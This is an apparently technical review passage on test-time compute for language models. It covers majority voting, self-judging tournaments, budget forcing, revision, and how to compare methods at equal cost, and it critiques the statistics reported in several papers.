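The baseline system gave gpt-oss-120b the same prompt eight times per problem at a temperature of 1, with a Python tool available. It stopped early if four attempts agreed, and its vote gave more weight to confident attempts. Nitarach then replaced some or all of the eight prompts with others that told the model to try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, classify the problem before solving it, or begin by writing code.

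| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Baseline prompt only (21 runs) | 39.3 on average, from 34 to 42 |
| Five baseline, three others | 40 |
| Three baseline, five others | 40 |
| Two each of baseline and three others | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Work backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |
| Code first only (three runs) | 41, 38, 34 |

None of the changes reliably beat the baseline. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, the best of any variant, but 38 and 34 on the next two, for an average of 37.7.

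The data don't support Nitarach's further conclusion that more variety makes the results steadily worse. Most variants had only one run, and the baseline's standard deviation was 1.7 problems, so a single run would have to differ from the baseline's average by about 3.5 problems to stand out from chance. None of the single runs in the table differs by that much. The three mixtures average 39.3, the same as the baseline. The experiment makes a large gain from varied prompts unlikely but doesn't rule out a small gain or loss.

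The paper's explanation is also weaker than it seems. Nitarach argues that varied prompts cannot help because the errors of different attempts are already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated. As evidence, the paper estimates the correlation for each problem, and all 19 estimates are negative. But the formula subtracts the square of the success rate in the same N attempts, which makes the estimate equal −1/(N − 1) however many of them succeed. The result is always −0.5 for three attempts and −0.14 for eight.

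Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31.0 problems over three runs with eight attempts per problem, about eight fewer than gpt-oss-120b. In a single run with 32 attempts per problem, its score fell to 26. The time limit stayed the same, so each attempt had less time, and accuracy per attempt fell from 61% to 52%.

Better selection among the answers might still raise scores. The contest's organisers estimated gpt-oss-120b's pass@20 at about 45.5 problems and its pass@100 at about 49. Nitarach compares the first figure with the best voted score, 42, and attributes the gap to correct answers that lost the vote. The comparison is rough because the organisers used a separate, private set of problems and 20 attempts instead of eight. The 42 also came from the luckiest of 21 runs. The average run was 6.2 problems below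 the organisers' figure, and some of that gap must come from having fewer attempts.

### Models as judges of their own attempts

A model can also choose among its attempts by judging them. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, each score 128 of their own attempts per question. The questions came from HMMT February 2025, a programming benchmark and a set of puzzles. Their method divides the attempts into random groups of four, has the model score the attempts in each group together, and repeats this with new groups. On HMMT and the puzzles, its best accuracy was two to seven points higher than that of the strongest competing method. Across all three benchmarks, however, accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

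To find out why, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs consisting of one correct and one incorrect attempt. Let q be the probability that the judge scores the incorrect attempt at least as high as the correct one. They split this error into two parts,

q = q² + q(1 − q),

where q² measures bias and q(1 − q) measures inconsistency between repeated judgements. If the judge gets a pair wrong 30% of the time, averaging many judgements will usually put the pair in the right order. If it gets the pair wrong 70% of the time, averaging makes the wrong order more certain. More judging reduced the inconsistency, but the bias levelled off, and the team estimates that with enough computation bias would account for 91–99% of the remaining error.

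Even a good judge may not recover all of the 14.3 points, because coverage counts a correct final answer even if the model reached it by luck or faulty reasoning, and a judge could reasonably reject such an attempt. Still, the gap between one attempt and several is large for current models. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points between pass@1 and pass@5, and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9.

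### Choosing the best of 32 proofs

Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, so Balunovic and colleagues had the models judge their own proofs for the 2025 IMO. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one through a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time and advancing the one it preferred. Choosing one proof out of 32 takes five rounds and 31 comparisons. Human judges then marked only the winner.

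GPT-5 scored highest, with 16 out of 42 points (38%), three points short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points and o3 scored 7. The team ran the whole procedure four times, so GPT-5 wrote 768 proofs to produce 24 submissions, at a cost of about $200.

One judge briefly looked through some of the models' unselected proofs and guessed that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. A model doesn't need to be very good at comparing proofs to produce such a large improvement. Suppose 10% of the proofs for a problem are correct, and the model prefers the correct proof in 70% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect one. The share of correct proofs rises from 10% to 14% after the first round, then to 18%, 24%, 32% and 40% over the next four. Choosing at random would leave it at 10%.

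The tournament can't help if none of the 32 proofs is correct. GPT-5 scored zero on two of the six problems in all four runs, but the results don't show whether it wrote no correct proof or wrote one and rejected it. The judge noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, which suggests the models were not simply choosing the most polished text.

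The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 10% figure is one person's impression of a subset of proofs from several models. To measure it for GPT-5, the team could have had the judges grade one randomly chosen proof per problem in each run, which would have added only 24 proofs to their work.

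## Testing methods that reason longer or revise

Instead of starting a question again 64 times, a model can spend the extra computation on a single attempt, checking its working or dropping an approach that fails. Researchers lengthen an attempt in three main ways:

- **Effort setting:** the developer trains the model to reason at several lengths, and the user chooses a level such as low, medium or high.
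- **Budget forcing:** a program interferes with the text while the model is writing it. When the model tries to write the marker that ends its thinking, the program suppresses the marker and adds a word such as "Wait", and the model carries on. The program can also insert the marker early, which makes the model answer with whatever it has.
- **Critique and revision:** the model rewrites a finished answer in response to criticism.

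### The s1 experiment

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's gains from longer reasoning, and introduced budget forcing. They collected 1,000 varied, difficult questions with worked solutions from a Gemini model and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes on 16 processors. In one example of budget forcing, the resulting model, s1-32B, counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. The program added "Wait", and the model then reread the word and counted three.

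A week later the team released s1.1, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same questions. The table gives both models' scores in per cent.

| Model | Times "Wait" added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B | 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| s1-32B | 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1-32B | 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
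| s1.1 | 0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1 | 1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 62.6 |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

On AIME 2024, s1-32B went from 15 correct answers to 17. The gains leveled off at about six extensions, and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

A difference of two questions is weak evidence. For two training sets whose AIME scores differed by one question, the same paper reports a 95% interval of −13.3 to +20.0 points for the difference. The steady rise on AIME 2025 makes chance a less likely explanation for s1-32B's gains, but the better-trained s1.1 gained nothing on either exam. The AIME evidence that the choice of word matters is equally weak. With two extensions, the model solved one more question with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all.

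### Longer reasoning against voting

Muennighoff and colleagues also concluded that longer reasoning is more effective than majority voting, but they tested the two methods on different models. They tested longer reasoning on s1-32B, and majority voting, with up to 64 attempts per question, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that was trained further to make s1-32B.

With a single attempt, Qwen scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, and s1-32B scored 50.0% before any forcing. Training added 23.3 points, and forcing added another 6.7. To match s1-32B with forcing, Qwen with voting would have had to make up for both gains. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a member of the s1 team, repeats the conclusion based on the same two models.

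A fair test would apply both methods to s1-32B with the same number of tokens. Another experiment in the s1 paper comes closer because all its methods use s1-32B. The best method was a search in which a separate model scored partial solutions, followed by a vote over 16 results. It did better than either plain voting or prompting the model to take more steps, which contradicts a general claim that longer reasoning works best.

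### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), budget forcing failed on a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. As the program forced more rounds, average thinking rose from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily. On one question, about a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10, the model found the correct answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens and confirmed it when the program made it continue. After another "Wait", it tried a different method, got two conflicting lengths, and submitted 15.

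*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that repeated "Wait" prompts first raised accuracy and then lowered it. It attributes the early gains to more varied answers rather than better reasoning, and recommends using the tokens for separate attempts and a vote among their answers. The study covered only mid-sized models.

Forcing has helped in other cases. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), long inputs had made two models reason more briefly than usual on IMO-AnswerBench. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to these shortened attempts improved both models' accuracy. Forcing may work best on a model that has stopped too early. That would fit the difference between s1-32B and the 1.5B model. The forced attempts of s1-32B averaged only 7,320 thinking tokens on AIME 2024, while the 1.5B model wrote 17,000 without forcing. However, nobody has tested this explanation directly across these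 models.

How a model's reasoning is extended may also matter. In *The Markovian Thinker*, the model reasoned in chunks, each starting from the question and a short piece of the previous chunk. With up to 128,000 tokens, it reliably solved several AIME 2025 questions that it had rarely solved with less thinking.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against tokens

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to test a 32B DeepSeek-R1 model at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives some of the scores in per cent. The AIME column covers the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025.

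| Thinking budget (tokens) | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 48.2 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 53.1 |

The shape of such a curve depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens adds 8.7 points on AIME, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 adds 7.3. Progress looks nearly steady on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of tokens covers the same distance, but on a linear axis the slope falls by more than half.

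The left side of the curve mostly shows the effect of interruption. At 2,000 tokens, the program stops a model that would often have written much more. The rise shows that stopping the model early lowers accuracy, but not that making it continue past the point where it stops on its own would help. In the s1 paper's AIME curve, only the three rightmost points involve adding "Wait" to make the model continue.

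On the right, Zhou and colleagues report a statistically significant decline after 12,000 tokens. The AIME score drops by 0.9 points, but one question out of 60 is worth 1.7. They describe a single deterministic run at each budget, which could not produce a score of 55.8% because that would require 33.5 correct answers. It is plausible that scores level off, but the claim that they decline needs better evidence.

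Another kind of curve plots accuracy against the length of a model's ordinary answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers to six mathematics sets were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens. The pattern remained among answers that finished well before the token limit. But hard questions produce both longer answers and more errors. If a model solves an easy question 90% of the time in about 3,000 tokens and a hard one 20% of the time in about 15,000, its short answers will be far more accurate than its long ones, even if more reasoning would help on both questions.

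Comparing attempts at the same question removes this problem, but an attempt may still be long because it went wrong. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled s1-32B's answers until they fitted a length limit, tighter limits tended to give higher accuracy. They suggest that an attempt on the right track finishes quickly, while one that has gone wrong backtracks and so runs longer.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", combines several tests to measure the effect of reasoning length. It caps the thinking, extends it with budget forcing, and compares eight uncapped answers to each item by length. It does not use gpt-oss's effort levels for this purpose, because changing the level also changes the prompt. An effort setting can still be useful, but a gain from it does not show that the additional tokens caused the improvement.

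### Unfinished answers

If a share u of attempts run out of tokens and the grader marks them wrong, then

score = (1 − u)a,

where a is the accuracy of the finished attempts. Suppose a method that reasons longer raises a from 60% to 70% but also raises u from 5% to 20%. The score falls from 57% to 56%, which hides the improvement. A method that shortens answers can have the opposite effect, as with D-COT, whose GPQA Diamond score rose although its readable answers became less accurate. A higher token limit might remove some or all of such a gain.

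When the s1 paper tested longer prompted reasoning with up to 512 steps, 12 of the 30 AIME responses exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle. Accuracy dropped sharply, but those 12 responses alone meant it could not have been higher than 60%, however good the reasoning was.

Forcing a model to answer at its token limit avoids automatic zeros but introduces guesses. A cap of about 30,000 tokens raised s1-32B's score by one point on GPQA Diamond and did not change it on AIME 2024. Guesses are more often correct on multiple-choice questions like those in GPQA, so they may account for one of the three points that s1-32B appeared to gain there when "Wait" was added once.

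Discarding long answers can leave very little data. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) generated 32 answers per question and grouped them by length into five levels of "effort". They kept only answers within 2,048 tokens, which left 11.1% of the GPQA answers and 3.1% of the AIME answers, or about one per AIME question. They warn that this filtering may overstate accuracy and is not the same as controlling the model's effort.

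A tight token or time limit can also make reasoning look useless. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models did better if they skipped the thinking stage than if a program cut their thinking short. This is relevant to anyone with a small token budget, but it is weak evidence about reasoning that has room to finish. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), 96.1% of the answers that a model's thinking mode delivered within 2.1 seconds contained no thinking at all. The late answers had gained more on average, so the deadline excluded much of the benefit the test was meant to measure.

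### Repaired and spoiled answers

Any method that changes a draft answer can correct an error or introduce one. Let p be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r. Subtracting p gives

gain = (1 − p)r − pd.

Revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy p is below r/(r + d). With r = 20% and d = 5%, this threshold is 80%. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

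| Accuracy before revision | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| 60% | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 4.85 | −4.25 |

A method that adds ten points to a weak model could therefore lower the accuracy of one that has nearly saturated the benchmark. In practice, the rates will differ between models. A stronger model may spoil fewer correct answers, but its remaining errors may be harder to repair. At 97% accuracy with r = 20%, revision must spoil fewer than one correct answer in 160 to improve accuracy. Even if it spoiled none, it would add only 0.6 points, which is less than one answer out of the 120 in a typical MathArena run of AIME.

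Accuracy can also level off over repeated revisions without any loops or faults. If each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers (r) and makes 5% of the correct ones wrong (d), a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 57.5%, 63.1% and 67.3% over three rounds. Further rounds bring it closer to 80% but never above it.

As with the problems selected for Apex, a high repair rate can come from trying again. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would repair 60% of its errors by answering again, but it would also spoil 40% of its correct answers, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. Researchers therefore need to report both rates. They also can't use the reference answers to choose which drafts to revise, because then only wrong drafts would be revised and d, the share of correct answers spoiled, would always be zero.

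Neither rate can be calculated from total scores alone. The two-question gain of s1-32B on AIME 2024 could come from two repairs and no spoiled answers, or from five repairs and three spoiled answers. Zhou and colleagues counted both kinds of change, but their counts conflict with their scores. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 43 repairs and 61 spoiled answers on AIME, which should have lowered accuracy, yet their reported accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. They rely on these counts to conclude that further thinking does more harm than good after about 7,000 tokens.

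### Mathematics and science compared

Higher effort settings usually raise scores more on contest mathematics than on GPQA. The usual explanation is that extra reasoning helps a model derive an answer but cannot supply a fact it never learned. Muennighoff and colleagues collected scores for OpenAI's o3-mini that allow a rough test of this explanation. The last column shows each gain as a share of the errors at low effort, because a model that already scores 96% has little room to improve.

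| Benchmark | Low effort | High effort | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 42.1 | 80.9 | 38.8 | 67% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.3 | 83.8 | 27.5 | 63% |
| MATH-500 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 2.1 | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.6 | 79.7 | 9.1 | 31% |

MATH-500 gained the fewest percentage points, although it is entirely mathematics. But high effort removed a larger share of errors on all three mathematics sets than on GPQA, as the explanation predicts. It removed 31% of GPQA errors, and correcting for guessing would not change that figure, because the correction increases the errors at both effort levels by the same factor. Flawed questions make only a modest difference. If they accounted for five percentage points of the errors at both levels, high effort would have removed 37% of the remaining errors.

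The budget-forcing results fit the explanation less well. Extending s1.1's reasoning twice added three points to its score on GPQA and nothing on AIME, though three points is only six questions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, raising the budget from 2,000 tokens to the best level removed 29% of the errors on AIME and 24% on GPQA, so the two benchmarks barely differed. Stopping early probably lowers accuracy on any question that needs several steps. The larger contrast for o3-mini could also come from its training, if that relied heavily on mathematics questions with easily checked answers.

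Comparing whole benchmarks is a crude test because some GPQA questions also require derivations. One asks for the energy levels of a particle in the potential ½kr² + (3/2)kr² cos²θ. Since x = r cos θ, this equals 2kx² + ½ky², which describes two independent oscillators, one with twice the frequency of the other. A solver who remembers the standard formula for an oscillator can then write down E = ħ√(k/m)(2nₓ + n_y + 3/2), where nₓ and n_y are whole numbers starting at zero. In a more precise test, experts would label each GPQA question by how much derivation it needs before any model is run. Researchers would then check whether higher effort helps most on the questions that need the most derivation.

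## Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that uses more computation on a question will often beat a single short attempt, so it is more useful to compare it with the best other use of the same computation. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests a method in which Qwen3-4B answers a question, checks its answer and changes it if the checks fail. In one version, a small classifier decides which answers to check. The table gives the results on MATH-500.

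| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0 | 4,313 |
| Check every answer | 75.5 | 8,125 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3 | 7,104 |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0 | 5,124 |

(The averages include prompts and a short extra call that asks for an answer when an attempt runs out of tokens.)

Selective checking scores 17 points higher than the short attempt, but only 0.3 points higher than the longer attempt while using 39% more tokens. Many of the short attempts failed because they ran out of tokens, so much of the apparent benefit of checking probably came from giving the model enough tokens to finish.

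The best alternative also depends on the benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. A five-sample vote raised accuracy to 78.4%, using about five times as many tokens.

### Units of cost

Two methods can be equal by one measure of resource use and very different by another. Suppose a model can make eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each and take a vote, or make one attempt of 80,000 tokens.

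| Unit | Eight short attempts | One long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 8 | 1 |
| Tokens | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Arithmetic with the model's weights (relative) | 1 | 1 |
| Reading stored data about earlier tokens (relative) | 1 | 8 |
| Elapsed time if attempts run side by side (relative) | 1 | 8 or more |
| Money at a fixed price per token (relative) | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row reflects how these models work. A model stores some data for every token and reads all of it back each time it writes another, so the total amount of reading grows with the square of the length. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in their cost formula. For N attempts of L tokens each and a short prompt, it is approximately

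cost = 2NPL + (r + I)NDL².

P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of stored data per token, and r depends on the model's design. I measures how slowly the processor moves data compared with how fast it calculates. The first term is the same for both options, but the second is eight times larger for the long attempt.

Token counts are also misleading when the models differ in size, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. *CoBa* (2026), a paper on dividing a budget between attempts and judges, therefore measures tokens weighted by model size, in addition to plain tokens, model calls and elapsed time.

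Using more processors to get answers faster can increase the total processor time per answer. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning models on MATH-500 with one or more processors. Four processors made a 14B model only 1.7 times faster on average, so each answer took 2.4 times as much processor time. The 1.5B models were slower on several processors than on one.

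### Leaving out the cost of a judge

Comparisons of best-of-N with voting often give both methods the same number of attempts and ignore the cost of the judge. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, calculate the full cost as

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of attempts, V is the number of times the judge checks each one, and λ is the length of a check relative to an attempt. The judge is the same size as the model that writes the attempts.

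Suppose a model makes eight attempts and the judge checks each one four times, writing as much per check as the attempt contained. This uses as much computation as 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 attempts, so the judge's choice should be compared with a vote over 40 attempts. If the judge's choice scores 64% and that vote scores 66%, the judge is the worse method by two points. If a vote over the original eight attempts scores 60%, comparing the judge with that vote would make it look four points better.

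Singhi and colleagues found a similar reversal with Llama 3.1 8B on 128 MATH problems. The judge matched voting with a quarter as many attempts, but needed eight times as much computation to do so once its checks were counted. At very large budgets the judge outperformed voting, because voting stopped improving at around 128 attempts. The judge's final advantage was 3.8%, using 128 times the computation.

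Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the judge nearly doubled the best score from voting but used 256 times as much computation. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, the judge needed four times the computation to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a gain of 2.5% took 256 times the computation and amounted to fewer than two questions, because the test used only 64. The formula also slightly favours the judge, because it counts the text the judge writes but not the attempts the judge reads.

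### Small models with more compute against larger models

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether extra test-time compute could replace a larger model. On 500 MATH questions, they compared Google's PaLM 2-S*, using versions trained to revise answers or to score the steps of a solution, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once.

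The comparison held constant the total arithmetic for training and answering. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and answering takes about two. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can therefore use k times its normal computation on each answer, where

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

R is the number of tokens the model will write in use, divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, the three values of R in the study give very different allowances:

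| R | Computation allowed per answer (multiple of one normal answer) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best strategy for each level. The small model with extra compute generally did better than the larger model on the three easiest levels and sometimes on the fourth, especially when R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions or when R was high. No search method made much progress on the fifth level.

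The result supports a narrower claim than "a small model can match one 14 times larger", because much of the small model's allowance comes from the training compute saved by its smaller size. Someone choosing between two existing models saves no training compute, so the allowance falls to 14 times the compute of a normal answer, which is even less favourable to the small model than R = 22. The comparison also leaves out the compute for the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty.

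Some later claims were much stronger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1B model beat a 405B model on MATH-500, and that a 7B model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that earlier work overrated small models because it ignored the time needed to read stored data. Smaller models store less data, but not in proportion to their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B stores 3.5 gigabytes, almost three times the size of the model, while Qwen3-32B stores only 8 gigabytes. With this reading time included, a 14B model was more efficient on AIME 2024 than a 4B or 8B model, even at accuracies below 40%. They recommend increasing model size to about 14B before using longer reasoning or more attempts, although the threshold was 7B in another model family. Their tests with repeated attempts measured coverage, so they did not account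 for the computation needed to choose an answer or for errors in choosing it.

### SELF-POT

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared cheap and expensive models in dollars. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. The team fixed the tasks and recorded digital fingerprints of the files before testing any method, so it could not later swap in tasks that favoured one method. The mathematics problems came from public sets (Apex, the Apex Shortlist and Omni-MATH), so some models may have seen them in training.

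A single answer in mathematics could use up to 131,072 tokens. The other methods had budgets of two or four times that amount:

- **Two answers (twice the budget):** a majority vote chooses between them.
- **Three answers and a judge (four times):** the same model reads all three and picks one.
- **Revision (four times):** the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, unless the critique finds nothing wrong.

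The team priced every call, including critiques and judgements, at fixed rates. The table shows accuracy on the 60 mathematics problems, with the average cost per problem in brackets.

| Model | One answer | Three answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% (5.1¢) | 86.7% (17.6¢) |
| GLM-5 | 65.0% (17.5¢) | 68.3% (61.8¢) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.3% (2.6¢) | 58.3% (9.6¢) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 51.7% (4.8¢) | 50.0% (15.6¢) |
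| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.7% (3.8¢) | 45.0% (15.1¢) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% (10.3¢) | – |

Extra compute helped four of the five cheap models, and the average gain across all five was four points. DeepSeek gained the most, going from 46 correct answers to 52. But Opus solved 57 problems with one answer per problem, and it cost 41% less than DeepSeek with three answers and a judge. At these prices, switching to Opus was a better use of money than the test-time method.

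A model with a lower price per token can cost more per problem. GLM-5 costs $3.20 per million output tokens and Opus costs $20, yet one answer from GLM-5 cost more. Dividing the costs by the token prices suggests that Opus wrote about 5,000 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek wrote about 147,000 for its three answers and judgement. That is almost 30 times as many tokens, but DeepSeek cost 1.7 times as much.

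DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At half price, three answers and a judge cost 8.8 cents, so DeepSeek is cheaper than Opus, though less accurate.

#### Voting, judging and revision

The team could not measure the benefit of voting with two answers, because the first answer wins any tie, so it also applied a majority vote to the three answers the judge had seen. Across the five models' 292 complete sets of three, voting chose a correct answer in 182 and the judge in 185, or 186 if the first available answer is counted when the judge chose none.

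The four-answer difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.1 percentage points. Voting also cost 12–21% less than using the judge, which means the judge itself cost 0.4 to 0.8 times as much as one more attempt. An equal-cost test would therefore give voting a fourth attempt on some of the problems, but the study did not run one.

Revision made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Qwen3-Next could handle enough text at once to run it. In mathematics, DeepSeek corrected two of its 14 wrong answers and kept all 46 correct ones, reaching 80.0% at 9.6 cents. One of the two corrections replaced a first attempt that had run out of tokens. Qwen3-Next corrected none of its 29 wrong answers and changed one of its 31 correct answers to a wrong one. Opus solved nine more problems than DeepSeek did with revision, for about the same price.

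#### How far the results go

The study ran each combination of model, method and task only once, so it can't separate a method's effect from luck. DeepSeek's improvement from 46 to 52 has a p-value of 3.1% on its own, but it is not significant after correction for the study's 44 comparisons. Opus's five-problem lead over DeepSeek's best result is also not significant at the 5% level, regardless of how many problems both models solved. The results don't suggest that DeepSeek had caught up, but they are too imprecise to measure the gap well.

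The budgets were also upper limits. Revision could use four times the budget of a single answer, but it cost only 1.9 times as much as a single answer for DeepSeek and 1.2 times as much for Qwen3-Next. The method that used three answers and a judge had the same limit and cost 3.3 to 3.9 times as much as a single answer. Because the two methods spent different amounts, the difference between their scores does not show which would do better with the same money.

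#### The other domains

The mathematics result holds only partly in the other three domains. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Domain | Opus, once | DeepSeek, once | DeepSeek's best with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (100) | 93 (2.8¢) | 99 (1.3¢) | 99 (2.7¢) |
| App workflows (160) | 148 (9.7¢) | 78 (2.0¢) | 82 (2.0¢) |
| Command line (30) | 13 ($1.93) | 3 (31¢) | 3 (36¢) |

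In programming, DeepSeek answering once was cheaper than every alternative and at least as accurate, so extra compute could improve almost nothing. Six of Opus's seven failures occurred because the grading system lacked a software library, and its score rises to 99 with the library installed. On workflows and command-line tasks, Opus scored far higher but cost much more, and no method raised the cheap models' average. Many of those runs failed because a model did not produce a plan or choice in the required format, so they are weak evidence about the value of planning.

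The programming results also depend heavily on how a method handles failures. Across the five cheap models, single answers solved 419 of 500 tasks, while three answers with a judge solved only 376, mostly because the judging stage often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437 at no extra cost. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples, without a judge, raised it to 453 and cost 12–49% less.

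### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

A model's reported scores can differ widely under the same benchmark name. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI says the gap may exist because OpenAI used better software around the model, more test-time compute or different problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, which would give a score of at least 15.5% on the 290 if they included all 180.

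The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. Access to tools can also differ. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python, but reports weaker results from the ordinary chat interface. Several factors changed at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the o3 gap.

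### What a fair comparison must report

- **A well-tuned single attempt.** Checking answers seemed to add 17 points on MATH-500 until Dip and colleagues raised the token limit of the first attempt.
- **The cost of every call.** The judge that Singhi and colleagues tested needed a quarter as many attempts as voting, but eight times the computation.
- **The cost of choosing a strategy.** Snell and colleagues used 2,048 uncharged attempts per question to estimate difficulty.
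- **Actual use as well as limits, in tokens, time and money.** SELF-POT's revision method used less than half its allowance, and DeepSeek's off-peak price changed whether it was cheaper than Opus.
- **A stronger model answering once.** Without Opus, DeepSeek's ten-point gain in mathematics would look like a good purchase.
- **The treatment of missing answers.** In programming, one rule for failed judgements changed a loss against single answers into a gain.
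- **Repeated runs and results for each question.** SELF-POT's single runs leave even a six-problem gain uncertain.
- **The exact model version, tools, software and questions.** Without them, readers can't explain why o3 scored 25% in one test and 10% in another.
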